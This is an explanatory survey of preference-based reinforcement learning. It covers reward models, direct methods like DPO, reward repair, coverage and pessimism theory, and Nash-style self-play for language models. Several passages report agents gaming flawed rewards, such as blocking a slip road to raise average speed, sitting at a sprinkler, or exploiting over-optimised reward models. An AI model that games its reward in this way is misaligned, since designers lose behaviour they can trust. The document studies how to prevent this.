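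In one experiment, a language model was trained to continue provocative prompts without producing toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while online DPO and P3O, the one-step method from which SP3O developed, compared whole continuations. SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O. As continuations got longer, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods slowed down. However, the comparisons depended only on the toxicity of each sentence, so the experiment did not test the idea that teachers look ahead.

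The method needs a very large number of answers. For episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, the robot experiments imply 900 pairs per round, 50 votes on each pair and 100 rounds, or about 4.5 million answers, compared with 5,500 for an Atari game in 2017. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method only suits tasks in which feedback is easy to get. They suggest replacing people with rules, an AI system or a learned model of the teacher's preferences, though the learned model would bring back much of what they had removed.

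### Learning from rewards and comparisons together

Some tasks have a usable reward for part of what matters, and it would be wasteful to ignore it. In the algorithm of Khorasani and colleagues, rewards and comparisons both train the policy through the same loss. In its simplest form, a teacher sees one state and two possible actions, and the predicted probability of choosing $a^+$ over $a^-$ is

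$$P(a^+\succ a^-\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)^{\alpha}}{\pi(a^+\mid s)^{\alpha}+\pi(a^-\mid s)^{\alpha}}.$$

If the policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.75 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.9 with $\alpha=2$. This is the contrastive formula for a single step, with no reference policy.

When numerical rewards are available, the algorithm learns Q-values from them in the usual way and uses these to generate artificial comparisons. It takes a state from the replay buffer and compares the action the agent chose there with the action it chose in the most similar other state. The action with the higher Q-value counts as preferred. The algorithm can then use real and artificial comparisons in the same update, and it can reuse old experience.

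Khorasani and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this procedure arrives at the same policy as soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses to train its agents. One assumption is that the teacher compares actions by their optimal Q-values, so the objection about knowing the best behaviour applies here too. They report that with comparisons generated from the true reward, the algorithm matched or beat soft actor-critic on six control tasks and trained more steadily. This result supports the loss function but is little evidence about learning from people. In a small grid world with partly simulated preferences, the algorithm did better than methods with a reward model and came close to an agent given the true reward.

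### What a separate reward is still good for

The direct methods make training simpler. Contrastive preference learning and DPO need one stage of supervised learning, with no reward model to tune and no agent that could exploit its errors. With a very large language model, not having to store and run a second network saves a meaningful amount of memory and computation. Inverse preference learning and SP3O save less, because the first still has to estimate values and the second needs new answers in every round.

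Without a reward model, though, it is harder to learn from experience that nobody has judged. After a few hundred answers, PEBBLE's reward model can score every step in the replay buffer, and the agent can practise indefinitely. The contrastive loss uses only the clips that the teacher compared. In simulated robotics, where experience is much easier to collect than human answers, giving up the reward model seems a poor choice. This probably explains why much of the work on reducing the number of labels still relies on reward models.

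A learned reward can also remain correct when the environment changes. If somebody puts a wall across the van's route, a penalty of 1 point per step is still correct, and the van can use it to plan a new route. The learned advantages would still be highest for driving straight ahead. Knox and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason to continue learning rewards, which may generalise better to changed environments. The practical benefit is less certain, since Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents trained on a frozen reward model often did badly even in the same game.

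Having a separate reward also makes failures easier to diagnose. Researchers found the flat rewards in the box-closing task by plotting the reward model's output along a clip. With some direct methods, one can still recover a reward. Inverse preference learning implies one that can be calculated, and DPO's log-probability ratios give one up to a term that depends on the prompt. But contrastive preference learning gives only advantages, which combine what the teacher wants with how the environment works. All of these methods also assume that some underlying score explains the teacher's choices, which rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

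With several agents, the difference between a reward and an advantage matters more, because the other agents are part of the environment and can change. If robot B always waits at the gap, going is robot A's best action and waiting has an advantage of −2. If B starts going every time, waiting becomes A's best action and going has an advantage of −4. The rewards in the table are the same in both cases. A reward model whose comparisons covered both situations would still be correct after B changed, but a policy that A had learned directly while B was waiting would make A collide with B.

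## When learned rewards fail, and what data make them reliable

A learned reward can still work after the other robot changes its behaviour only if it is accurate in situations that nobody has compared. Training tends to make this harder, as the endless Pong rallies of 2017 showed. As the agent changes its behaviour to collect more of the predicted reward, it moves from situations the teacher has judged into ones where the predictions are little more than guesses.

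The agent also tends to choose routes whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 100 untried routes are all worth 0, but the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that maximises predicted reward takes the route with the highest prediction, which will be about 2.5 on average.

Performance usually improves at first, because the reward predictions are accurate for behaviour close to what the teacher judged. With further training, the predicted reward may keep rising while the true reward falls, a problem called *over-optimisation*. New comparisons can correct the overestimates while the teacher is still answering, so a better test of the reward itself is to stop the questions and train a new agent on the fixed reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did with Atari games.

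### New agents on finished rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They used the true reward, which only the simulated teacher had seen, to score the new agents and the first agent, which had trained alongside the reward model.

One task was the half-cheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. In every run, the teacher gave 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the first agent trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

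Longer training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. In the 8-million-step runs, the first agent trained for 160,000 steps between rounds of questions, compared with 20,000 in the shortest runs, so most of its comparisons showed a robot that already ran well. In one example, clips from a long run clustered at high true rewards, whereas clips from a short run covered the whole range. A new agent begins by flailing, and the reward model had few comparisons showing which kinds of flailing were closer to running.

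McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not test it by putting poor clips back into the data. The effect is not universal, since longer training did not hurt the new agents in a small 10-by-10 grid. If the explanation is right, the 2017 practice of keeping only the latest 3,000 Atari labels suits the agent in training but removes the comparisons that a new agent would need.

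Another task shows more directly where a reward goes wrong. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a return near zero. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agent's performance was about the same either way, so it did not reveal this difference.

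The cause was the outside half, which the first agent rarely visited. The comparisons therefore hardly constrained the reward there, and single networks gave some outside cells very high values by accident. Averaging several networks reduces these errors. If one network gives an outside cell 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, which is less than the 10 available inside. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, and Driss and colleagues found that the members of an ensemble can become almost identical.

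Anyone who needs only one agent in one unchanging environment can keep the first agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method learns a policy and only uses a reward along the way. This matters because the main reason to keep a separate reward was to reuse it, for example with a better learning algorithm. Their evidence comes from simple tasks with simulated labels, and they do not claim that the same causes explain the failures in Atari.

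### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

A designer who can write a roughly correct reward may not need to learn one from scratch. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) introduce Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), an algorithm that uses comparisons to correct a faulty reward. They tested it on four tasks in which the designer's reward leads to bad behaviour.

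| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars cannot join | 361 |
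| Watering tomatoes | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

PBRR repeats three steps:

1. An agent trains on the current version of the reward.
2. The algorithm records runs by this agent and by a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The teacher compares each of the agent's runs with each of the reference runs.
3. A network learns a correction $g$ for every step, and the new reward is the designer's reward plus $g$.

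PBRR trains the correction $g$ with an unusual loss. It adds penalties on $g^2$ to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. These penalties apply to both runs when the designer's reward already ranks them correctly, and only to the preferred run when it does not. Suppose the designer's reward gives the agent's run 10 points, the reference run 4 and some untried behaviour 6, and the teacher prefers the reference run. The ordinary loss could fix the ranking by adding 7 points to the reference run, bringing it to 11, and the agent would then copy that run. PBRR tends to subtract 7 points from the agent's run instead, which leaves the untried behaviour with the highest score, so the agent tries it next.

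In all four tasks, PBRR did at least as well as every method that learned a reward from scratch or repaired one differently. With nine runs per method, it was significantly better than each of them at some point in training on every task except traffic. Learning from scratch was unstable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, one learned reward gave points for entering any cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed at a single tomato instead of watering them all. In the teacher's comparisons, runs with more visits to tomatoes had always been better.

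In the same study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also measured over-optimisation. New agents trained on the repaired rewards for pandemic policy, insulin and traffic performed close to the best achievable level. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, performance improved in the pandemic task and held up or improved in traffic, but eventually declined in the insulin task. They recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it only limits how far an agent can exploit the remaining errors. Someone without access to the true reward would not see when the decline began.

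Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference. The reference runs apparently don't need to be good, but they do need to differ from the agent's. A rival method that mostly compared the agent's runs with one another failed in the tomato task because all the runs headed for the sprinkler. The comparisons taught it to value the three tomatoes on the way there, and it never explored the others. PBRR itself did not recover in the tomato task when the initial reward was random. It can also stop at a policy that beats the reference policy but is not the best, since it avoids changing a reward that already ranks the pairs correctly.

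All of these labels came from a script that read the true reward of long runs. The researchers avoided short clips because of Knox and colleagues' objection to partial return. The results show what contrast between runs can achieve, but they don't show that it is practical to ask people these questions, since a person would have to judge 192 steps of pandemic policy thousands of times.

### Coverage: what the compared pairs have in common

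Theory gives a more exact account of which contrasts matter. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. For the arm with the coffee, the features might be its closeness to the laptop and the tilt of the cup, and $\theta$ contains their unknown weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher's choice between two options depends only on

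$$\theta^\top x,\qquad x=\phi(s,a_1)-\phi(s,a_0).$$

If both cups in a pair have the same tilt, the tilt cancels, and the answer gives no information about its weight. A dataset could contain thousands of level cups and thousands of spilled ones and still have this gap, if it only ever pairs level with level and spilled with spilled. Coverage is therefore a property of the pairs as well as of the recordings. Zhu and colleagues measure it with the matrix

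$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For any direction $u$ of length 1 in the space of features, $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the average squared difference between the two options in that direction. In the example it is zero for tilt.

When the teacher compares whole runs, $x$ is the difference between the two runs' summed features, which can leave further gaps. If the faster run in every pair also keeps the cup steadier, by the same amount, the comparisons determine the combined weight of speed and steadiness but not how much each contributes. So even data that include every relevant step may not determine the reward for a policy that is fast but careless.

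Some gaps are harmless. In an example from the paper, one state offers two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so no number of comparisons will reveal the weight of the first feature. But both actions have the same amount of it, so the weight cannot affect the choice. To avoid penalising a policy for such irrelevant uncertainty, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector $v$ from its features, and suggest using the feature vector that is most common in the data. The uncertainty about a policy $\pi$ is then

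$$U(\pi)=\left\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb E_s[\phi(s,\pi(s))]-v\big)\right\rVert,$$

where the small number $\lambda$ makes the inverse possible even if $\Sigma$ has gaps. A low $U$ means that the data cover the policy well. With $v=0$, the value of $U$ for the action (1, 1) grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$ it is never more than 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in weights fitted from $n$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, but they weight the error in each direction by how much the compared pairs differed in that direction. The measured error can therefore be tiny even when the estimate is entirely wrong about tilt, if the pairs barely differed in tilt. Similarly, a reward model can predict new comparisons almost perfectly when they resemble its training data, yet assign the wrong rewards when an agent behaves in ways the data didn't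 cover.

### Pessimism with two actions

Suppose the delivery van's usual route is closed and the van has to take route A or route B. The teacher has compared A with the usual route 100 times and preferred A 73 times. The teacher has compared B with the usual route only once, and preferred B. We give the usual route a score of 0 and assume that every score lies between −3 and 3.

The maximum-likelihood score for A is $\ln(73/27)=1.0$. For B it is 3, the highest value allowed, because B's single win is most probable when its score is as high as possible. The van therefore takes B. If the true scores are 1 for A and −1 for B, the van loses 2 points because of one lucky answer. B wins its only comparison with probability 0.27, so the expected loss is about 0.54. Another million comparisons between A and the usual route would not reduce this loss.

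A *pessimistic* learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before choosing. In this example, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons for the route, so a penalty of 0.45 for A (about two standard errors) corresponds to 4.5 for B.

| Route | Comparisons | Maximum-likelihood score | Penalty | Pessimistic score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
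| B | 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The van now takes A. The general algorithm does the same for policies. It forms the set of all weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well, scores each policy by the least favourable weights in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\big(\mathbb E_s[\phi(s,\pi(s))]-v\big)^\top\hat\theta-f\,U(\pi).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $f$ is the radius of the set, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

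With high probability the true weights are in the set, so no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value (measured relative to $v$). The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic score, so its true value is at least the pessimistic score of any rival $\pi$. That score is at most $2fU(\pi)$ below the rival's true value, so the chosen policy is worse than the rival by at most $2fU(\pi)$, as guaranteed.

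This bound depends only on how well the data cover the rival policy. If the data cover one good policy, the learner finds a policy about as good, even if the data cover bad policies poorly. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2023) extends this *single-policy coverage* result beyond linear rewards to more general classes of functions. With several agents the requirement is stricter, because the data must also show what each agent could gain by departing from an equilibrium.

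Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the plain method's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They simulated this problem 100 times for each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500. As the dataset grew, the plain method's estimate of the weights steadily improved, but its choice of action remained poor. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

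However, the pessimistic van still takes route A even if B is in fact worth 2, and so misses the better route. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a result about as good as A when the data cover only A. Pessimism makes sense when no more questions are possible, but if the teacher is still available, the uncertainty about B is a reason to ask about it. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference the earlier data cover worst. PBRR is similarly optimistic. It lowers the score of rejected behaviour and leaves untried behaviour attractive, which is acceptable because the next round of comparisons will reveal any mistake.

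### When the assumptions fail

The linear theorem requires known, fixed features. For a nonlinear reward function, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not vanish with more data, and they leave open how to remove it. Less formally, the true reward still minimises the loss with unlimited comparisons if the chosen class of functions contains it, but other rewards may fit equally well where the data have gaps. Zhu and colleagues' result for whole runs also assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, because it must calculate which features an untried policy would encounter.

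With a deep network, nobody can calculate the set of plausible rewards exactly, so developers use rougher forms of pessimism, such as offline algorithms that give low values to unfamiliar actions, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Zhu and colleagues think their theorem justifies such penalties in language model training. But how well the penalty works depends heavily on the reference policy. In the experiments with faulty rewards, keeping the agent close to a mediocre reference policy worked less well than PBRR, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty.

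The rewards must also be bounded. When two scores differ greatly, a teacher gives nearly the same answer every time, so the answers reveal little about the exact size of the difference. In the theorem, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $(2+e^D+e^{-D})^2$, where $D$ is the largest possible difference between two scores. This factor is about 91 for $D=2$ and 485 million for $D=10$. Sums of rewards over long runs can easily differ by 10, so the theorem helps identify which policies the data support but is of little use for planning how many labels to collect. The factor describes the worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer comparisons.

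*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that a large body of statistical work shows maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, what the reward model converges to can depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the fitted scores are all equal. If it contains A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, A comes first, C second and B last. If B and C are the frequent pair instead, B comes first. Pessimism offers no protection, because more data in the same proportions would only make the learner more confident in its ranking.

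A different problem arises when the teacher judges single actions by their long-term value. A pessimistic learner needs a range of plausible values for every policy it might choose, but these comparisons give a range only for acting optimally after the judged action. Zhu and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. If the comparisons cover every relevant direction well, the learner does not need pessimism and can take the action with the highest estimated value.

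The Bradley-Terry model allows for some mistaken answers, but additional random mistakes distort the scores. If 10% of all answers flip at random, an option that should win 95% of the time wins 86%, and the difference in score falls from 2.94 to 1.82. An option that should win 60% of the time wins 58%, and the difference falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The better option still wins more often in each pair, but large differences shrink by more than small ones, which can change the order of behaviours that combine several advantages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier answers in the tomato task. PBRR still worked with slightly more noise, but it did worse when they halved the effect of every difference on the teacher's choice, so that a pair with 90% correct labels fell to 75%.

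Deliberately false answers are worse, because they can be consistent. If someone with an interest in route A supplied its 100 comparisons, the learner would give A a wrong score with low uncertainty, and the penalty for uncertainty would steer the van towards A. Pessimism protects against too few comparisons, but protecting against false ones requires a limit on how many there can be, or a trusted source of labels.

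## Preferences as a game between policies

Pessimism helps when comparisons are scarce, but not when no set of scores can fit the teachers' choices. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three kinds of teacher. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Each teacher is consistent, but if the three kinds are equally common, two-thirds of teachers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Preferences that run in a circle like this are *intransitive*.

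As with the circular preferences in the last section, all three options get the same Bradley-Terry score when each pair is compared equally often. If an agent maximises this reward, a tiny error in the scores determines which option it always picks. Whichever it picks, two-thirds of the teachers prefer the same alternative. An agent that picks each option a third of the time avoids this. Against a rival that always offers C, it wins with probability 1/3 when it offers A, 2/3 when it offers B and 1/2 when it offers C. Its average probability of winning is therefore 1/2, and it is also 1/2 against a rival that always offers A or always offers B.

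A policy competes with a copy of itself to be chosen by the teacher, and the equal mixture is the Nash equilibrium of this game. The copy is used only during training, so the finished system acts alone.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and others with first studying this problem, in 2023. The approach takes its name from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent a circle because it doesn't have to give each answer a score. With unlimited data, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset, whereas Bradley-Terry scores fitted to a circle do. The preference model can still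 be wrong about rare pairs when data is limited.

Averaging over the answers that two policies give yields $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the probability that $\pi$ wins. Munos and colleagues also add the usual penalty for departing from a reference policy, partly because the preference model is likely to be most accurate near the behaviour it learned from:

$$\mathcal P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

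One player chooses $\pi$ to maximise this quantity and the other chooses $\pi'$ to minimise it. The game treats both players alike, and with the penalty it has exactly one equilibrium, in which they use the same policy. To find it, Munos and colleagues use a form of mirror descent, which multiplies probabilities by a factor at each step instead of adding to them. Each round of their algorithm, Nash-MD, has three steps:

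1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: $\bar\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
2. Work out each answer's probability of winning against this mixture.
3. Make the winning answers more probable: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)}$.

Suppose the policy currently picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the reference policy picks them equally often, with $\eta=4$ and $\tau=0.125$. The mixture is then 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 46% and C 54%, so the new probabilities are 0.50, 0.21 and 0.29. The update has made A less likely and C, which beats A, more likely.

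Simpler methods of self-play can cycle forever from A to C to B and back to A. Only the average of all their policies approaches the equilibrium, and averaging requires storing every past version, which is impractical for a large language model. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy of Nash-MD converges without averaging. After $T$ rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau=0.125$ this is $512/(T+1)$, so the bound gives little information about the first few hundred rounds.

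The proof covers policies that list a probability for every answer. For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximate version that samples one answer from the current policy and one from the mixture, and rewards the first by its predicted chance of beating the second. They tested it on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. The best version won 60% of comparisons against a conventional reward-model baseline. Against the same baseline, plain self-play without the mixture won 49%, and a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference policy won 15%. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that either approach is superior, since the result also depends on the quality of the two learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) brings the theory closer to practice by proving convergence for policies with adjustable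 parameters, as in a neural network. Its analysis suggests that plain self-play may be unstable, and its algorithm adds a stabilising step.

### Self-play on control tasks

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to simulated robots. Its goal comes from voting theory, where the equilibrium mixture is called the minimax winner. The paper proves that training a single policy is enough to find it, so there is no need to train two against each other, which tends to be unstable. If both players start from the same policy and use the same learning rule, the symmetry of the game gives them the same feedback, so they make the same update and remain identical.

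Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) keeps the agent's latest 10 to 100 trajectories and has the teacher compare each new trajectory with them. The new trajectory's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins, so beating seven out of ten gives a reward of 0.7. The algorithm divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to an ordinary learner such as soft actor-critic. As the agent improves, better trajectories replace the stored ones, so the same behaviour receives a lower reward than before.

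Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they updated continuously during training. All the teachers were scripts.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Three groups whose combined choices form a circle over three options | SPO found the right mixture almost exactly; the reward model led to a single option |
| Higher true reward always wins | SPO matched or beat the reward model |
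| As above, with some answers flipped at random | SPO was level on some tasks and noticeably worse on others |
| High reward, but only a limited amount in the last quarter of the run | SPO consistently learned to hold back at the end; the reward model often struggled |

SPO's weakness under noise is expected, because a reward model averages out mistakes over many comparisons, while SPO uses each answer directly. It also needs many answers. A script can compare every new run with ten others, but few people would do so for thousands of episodes. Swamy and colleagues suggest training a preference model to help with the noise, though this would bring back some of the components they had removed.

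In another test, a four-legged robot moved about on a plane. For any final position, the teacher preferred positions a little further round the centre, and in any one direction it preferred positions further out. The equilibrium is therefore to end up in all directions equally often, at a distance from the centre. During training, the robot's final position circled the centre repeatedly. Averaged over training, this behaviour matches the equilibrium, but it is also the endless cycling that Nash-MD avoids. The last policy alone would probably favour one direction.

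### Comparing whole conversations

SPO compares complete trajectories, whereas Nash-MD compares single answers. In a conversation, a single answer can be hard to judge. For example, whether a chatbot was wise to ask for more details instead of answering at once depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore have the teacher compare finished conversations.

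To assign credit to single turns, they define a Q-value without a reward. Leaving out the penalty, it is the probability that the finished conversation will win if the agent gives answer $y$ now and then follows its policy:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x,y)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathcal P(x_{\text{end}}\succ\pi')\mid x,y\big].$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far. The rival policy $\pi'$ restarts from the first turn, because a good answer in a conversation that has already gone wrong may still lose to a conversation that went well throughout. Shani and colleagues prove that mirror descent with these Q-values converges to the equilibrium.

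They tested the method on a language model that plays a schoolteacher and has to explain a topic to a student. A second model plays the student, which is part of the environment and does not learn. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, labelled the training conversations and judged the final ones. It preferred their algorithm to a reward model trained on whole conversations in 71% of comparisons with a small schoolteacher model and 86% with a larger one.

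When Shani and colleagues used single-turn comparisons instead, the ranking reversed, and Nash-MD won only 37% of comparisons against a reward model. They suggest that the single-turn judgements were inaccurate and that Nash-MD moved further from the reference policy by optimising for those errors.

### What data the game needs

Nash-MD takes the preference model as given. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies how much data it takes to learn one well enough. For a fixed dataset, it uses the pessimism described in the last section. The learner keeps every preference function that fits the data reasonably well and scores each policy by its result against the strongest rival under the least favourable of these functions. The chosen policy falls short of the equilibrium by at most an amount proportional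 to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ measures coverage.

With a reward model, good coverage of one good policy was enough. Here $C$ is small only if the data show how the equilibrium policy fares against every possible rival, since any of them might beat it. Ye and colleagues note that this resembles a condition for games between several agents, and they doubt that language models can meet it because long answers from two models barely overlap. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, two models of the same family.

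They therefore recommend collecting new comparisons during training. In each round, the main policy plays the equilibrium of the current preference model, and a second policy, the *enhancer*, looks for answers whose comparison with the main policy's answers is most uncertain. They prove that with enough rounds and enough comparisons per round, at least one of the main policies is within any chosen error $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium. The number of comparisons needed per round grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

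Nobody can calculate this uncertainty for a large network, so in practice the enhancer picks the best of four answers from the main policy. After three rounds, the system won 78% of comparisons against the best offline version, as judged by the model that had also supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a different judge, its win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the offline version and 9.3% for direct preference optimisation. The two offline methods had a fixed set of labels, so the test is better evidence for collecting new labels than for the game formulation.

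### Random answers, and a leader who moves first

An equilibrium policy that randomises among answers seems odd if only one person will read them. Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where users need consistent results. Munos and colleagues defend it as fairer to a population with divided preferences. In such a population, an agent that maximises reward gives everyone the same answer and may switch to another after a slight change in the population. Swamy and colleagues similarly argue that randomising leaves no large group permanently dissatisfied.

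The defence is only partly convincing. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy also prevents sudden switches, because a tiny difference in reward then changes the probabilities only slightly. Nor does the equilibrium represent teachers in proportion to their numbers. If the three kinds of teacher make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, it picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, even though equally many teachers rank B and C first. However, no alternative beats the equilibrium, whereas maximising a reward model without a penalty would always produce A, although 60% of these teachers prefer C to A.

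Pásztor and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game, in which a *leader* gives an answer and a *follower* sees it and tries to give a better one. In the circle, the follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. The leader chooses the answer that loses least often to the follower's reply. In the 40/30/30 population this is A, which loses 60% of the time, while B and C each lose 70% of the time. Without a penalty, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises.

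The follower is also useful after training, when a user rejects the first answer. Suppose the three kinds of teacher are equally common, the leader picks at random, and a user wants A. Independent draws from the equal mixture produce A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. With the follower, the figures are 67% and 100%, because it picks a different option each time. Drawing from the mixture without repeats would do just as well in this small example, but a language model has too many near-identical answers for that rule to be enough.

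In an experiment with a small language model, the leader and Nash-MD were level, and each won about 61% of comparisons against a reward-based method. The follower won 59% against Nash-MD and 60.5% against the leader's answers, though it had the advantage of a second attempt. When Nash-MD was also told to improve its own answers, its second attempt won only 49%, so training for the follower's role seems to matter. In a larger experiment, the follower scored well on AlpacaEval 2 but got only 62% on a test of following exact instructions, compared with 72% for the leader. The preference model can apparently reward a revision that ignores part of the request.

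### Too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question the opponent itself. The equilibrium prepares for the worst possible rival, but nobody is trying to defeat a language model's answers in ordinary use. They propose to improve an answer repeatedly. From a current answer $x$, the next answer $y$ has probability

$$P(x,y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)},$$

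where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. If $U$ is the logarithm of the odds and the reference policy picks all three options equally often, then in the original circle the chain moves from A to C with probability 0.57, stays at A with probability 0.29 and moves to B with probability 0.14. After many steps, the distribution of answers settles down, and this final distribution is the new policy. Koriyama and Liang prove that the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, about 30% in this example.

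They also prove that when preferences are close to transitive, the Markov chain and the Nash equilibrium differ from a reward-based policy by almost the same small correction. The first step of either method nearly reproduces the reward-based policy, and the second supplies most of the correction. The 40/30/30 population is far from transitive, but even there the policies are similar if each method has an equal reference policy and a penalty weight of 1, with log-odds as the payoff in the game:

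| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward with penalty | 37.9% | 33.1% | 29.0% |
| Nash equilibrium with penalty | 38.7% | 31.2% | 30.1% |
| Markov chain | 37.7% | 31.8% | 30.6% |

The choice between the three methods therefore matters most when the penalty is weak, which is also when the learned model's errors do the most damage.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equilibrium is not cautious enough because it depends only on average win rates. Suppose one answer wins with probability 0.7 against each of the opponent's answers, while another wins with probability 0.9 against three-quarters of them and 0.1 against the rest. Both average 0.7, but against the worst quarter the first still wins with probability 0.7 and the second with only 0.1. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a *risk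 measure* that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Because different outcomes are bad for each player, this change could break the symmetry that lets one policy play itself. They prove that self-play still works for a broad class of risk measures, and that the game still has a single equilibrium.

They report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate. They are motivated by harm to a minority of vulnerable users, but most of their analysis applies the risk measure to the opponent's answers. Protecting these users would mean applying it to differences between people. Their framework allows this, but it requires data on who gave each label.

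### Whether real preferences are circular enough

Researchers have long disagreed about whether individuals have circular preferences. The three-teacher example shows only that a population can have them even if no individual does. Ye and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of human choices correctly, and take this as a sign that the model is too simple. However, if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model can do better than 70%, even if no preferences are circular. Repeated judgements of the same three answers would be better evidence, since a dataset that compares each answer only once cannot reveal a circle.

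Preference models can be worth using even when preferences contain no cycles. Ye and colleagues trained a preference model and a Bradley-Terry model on the same data, starting from the same language model. On a reasoning test, the preference model chose the better answer 95% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 88%. They were about equal on ordinary conversation. Reading two solutions side by side may make errors easier to spot.

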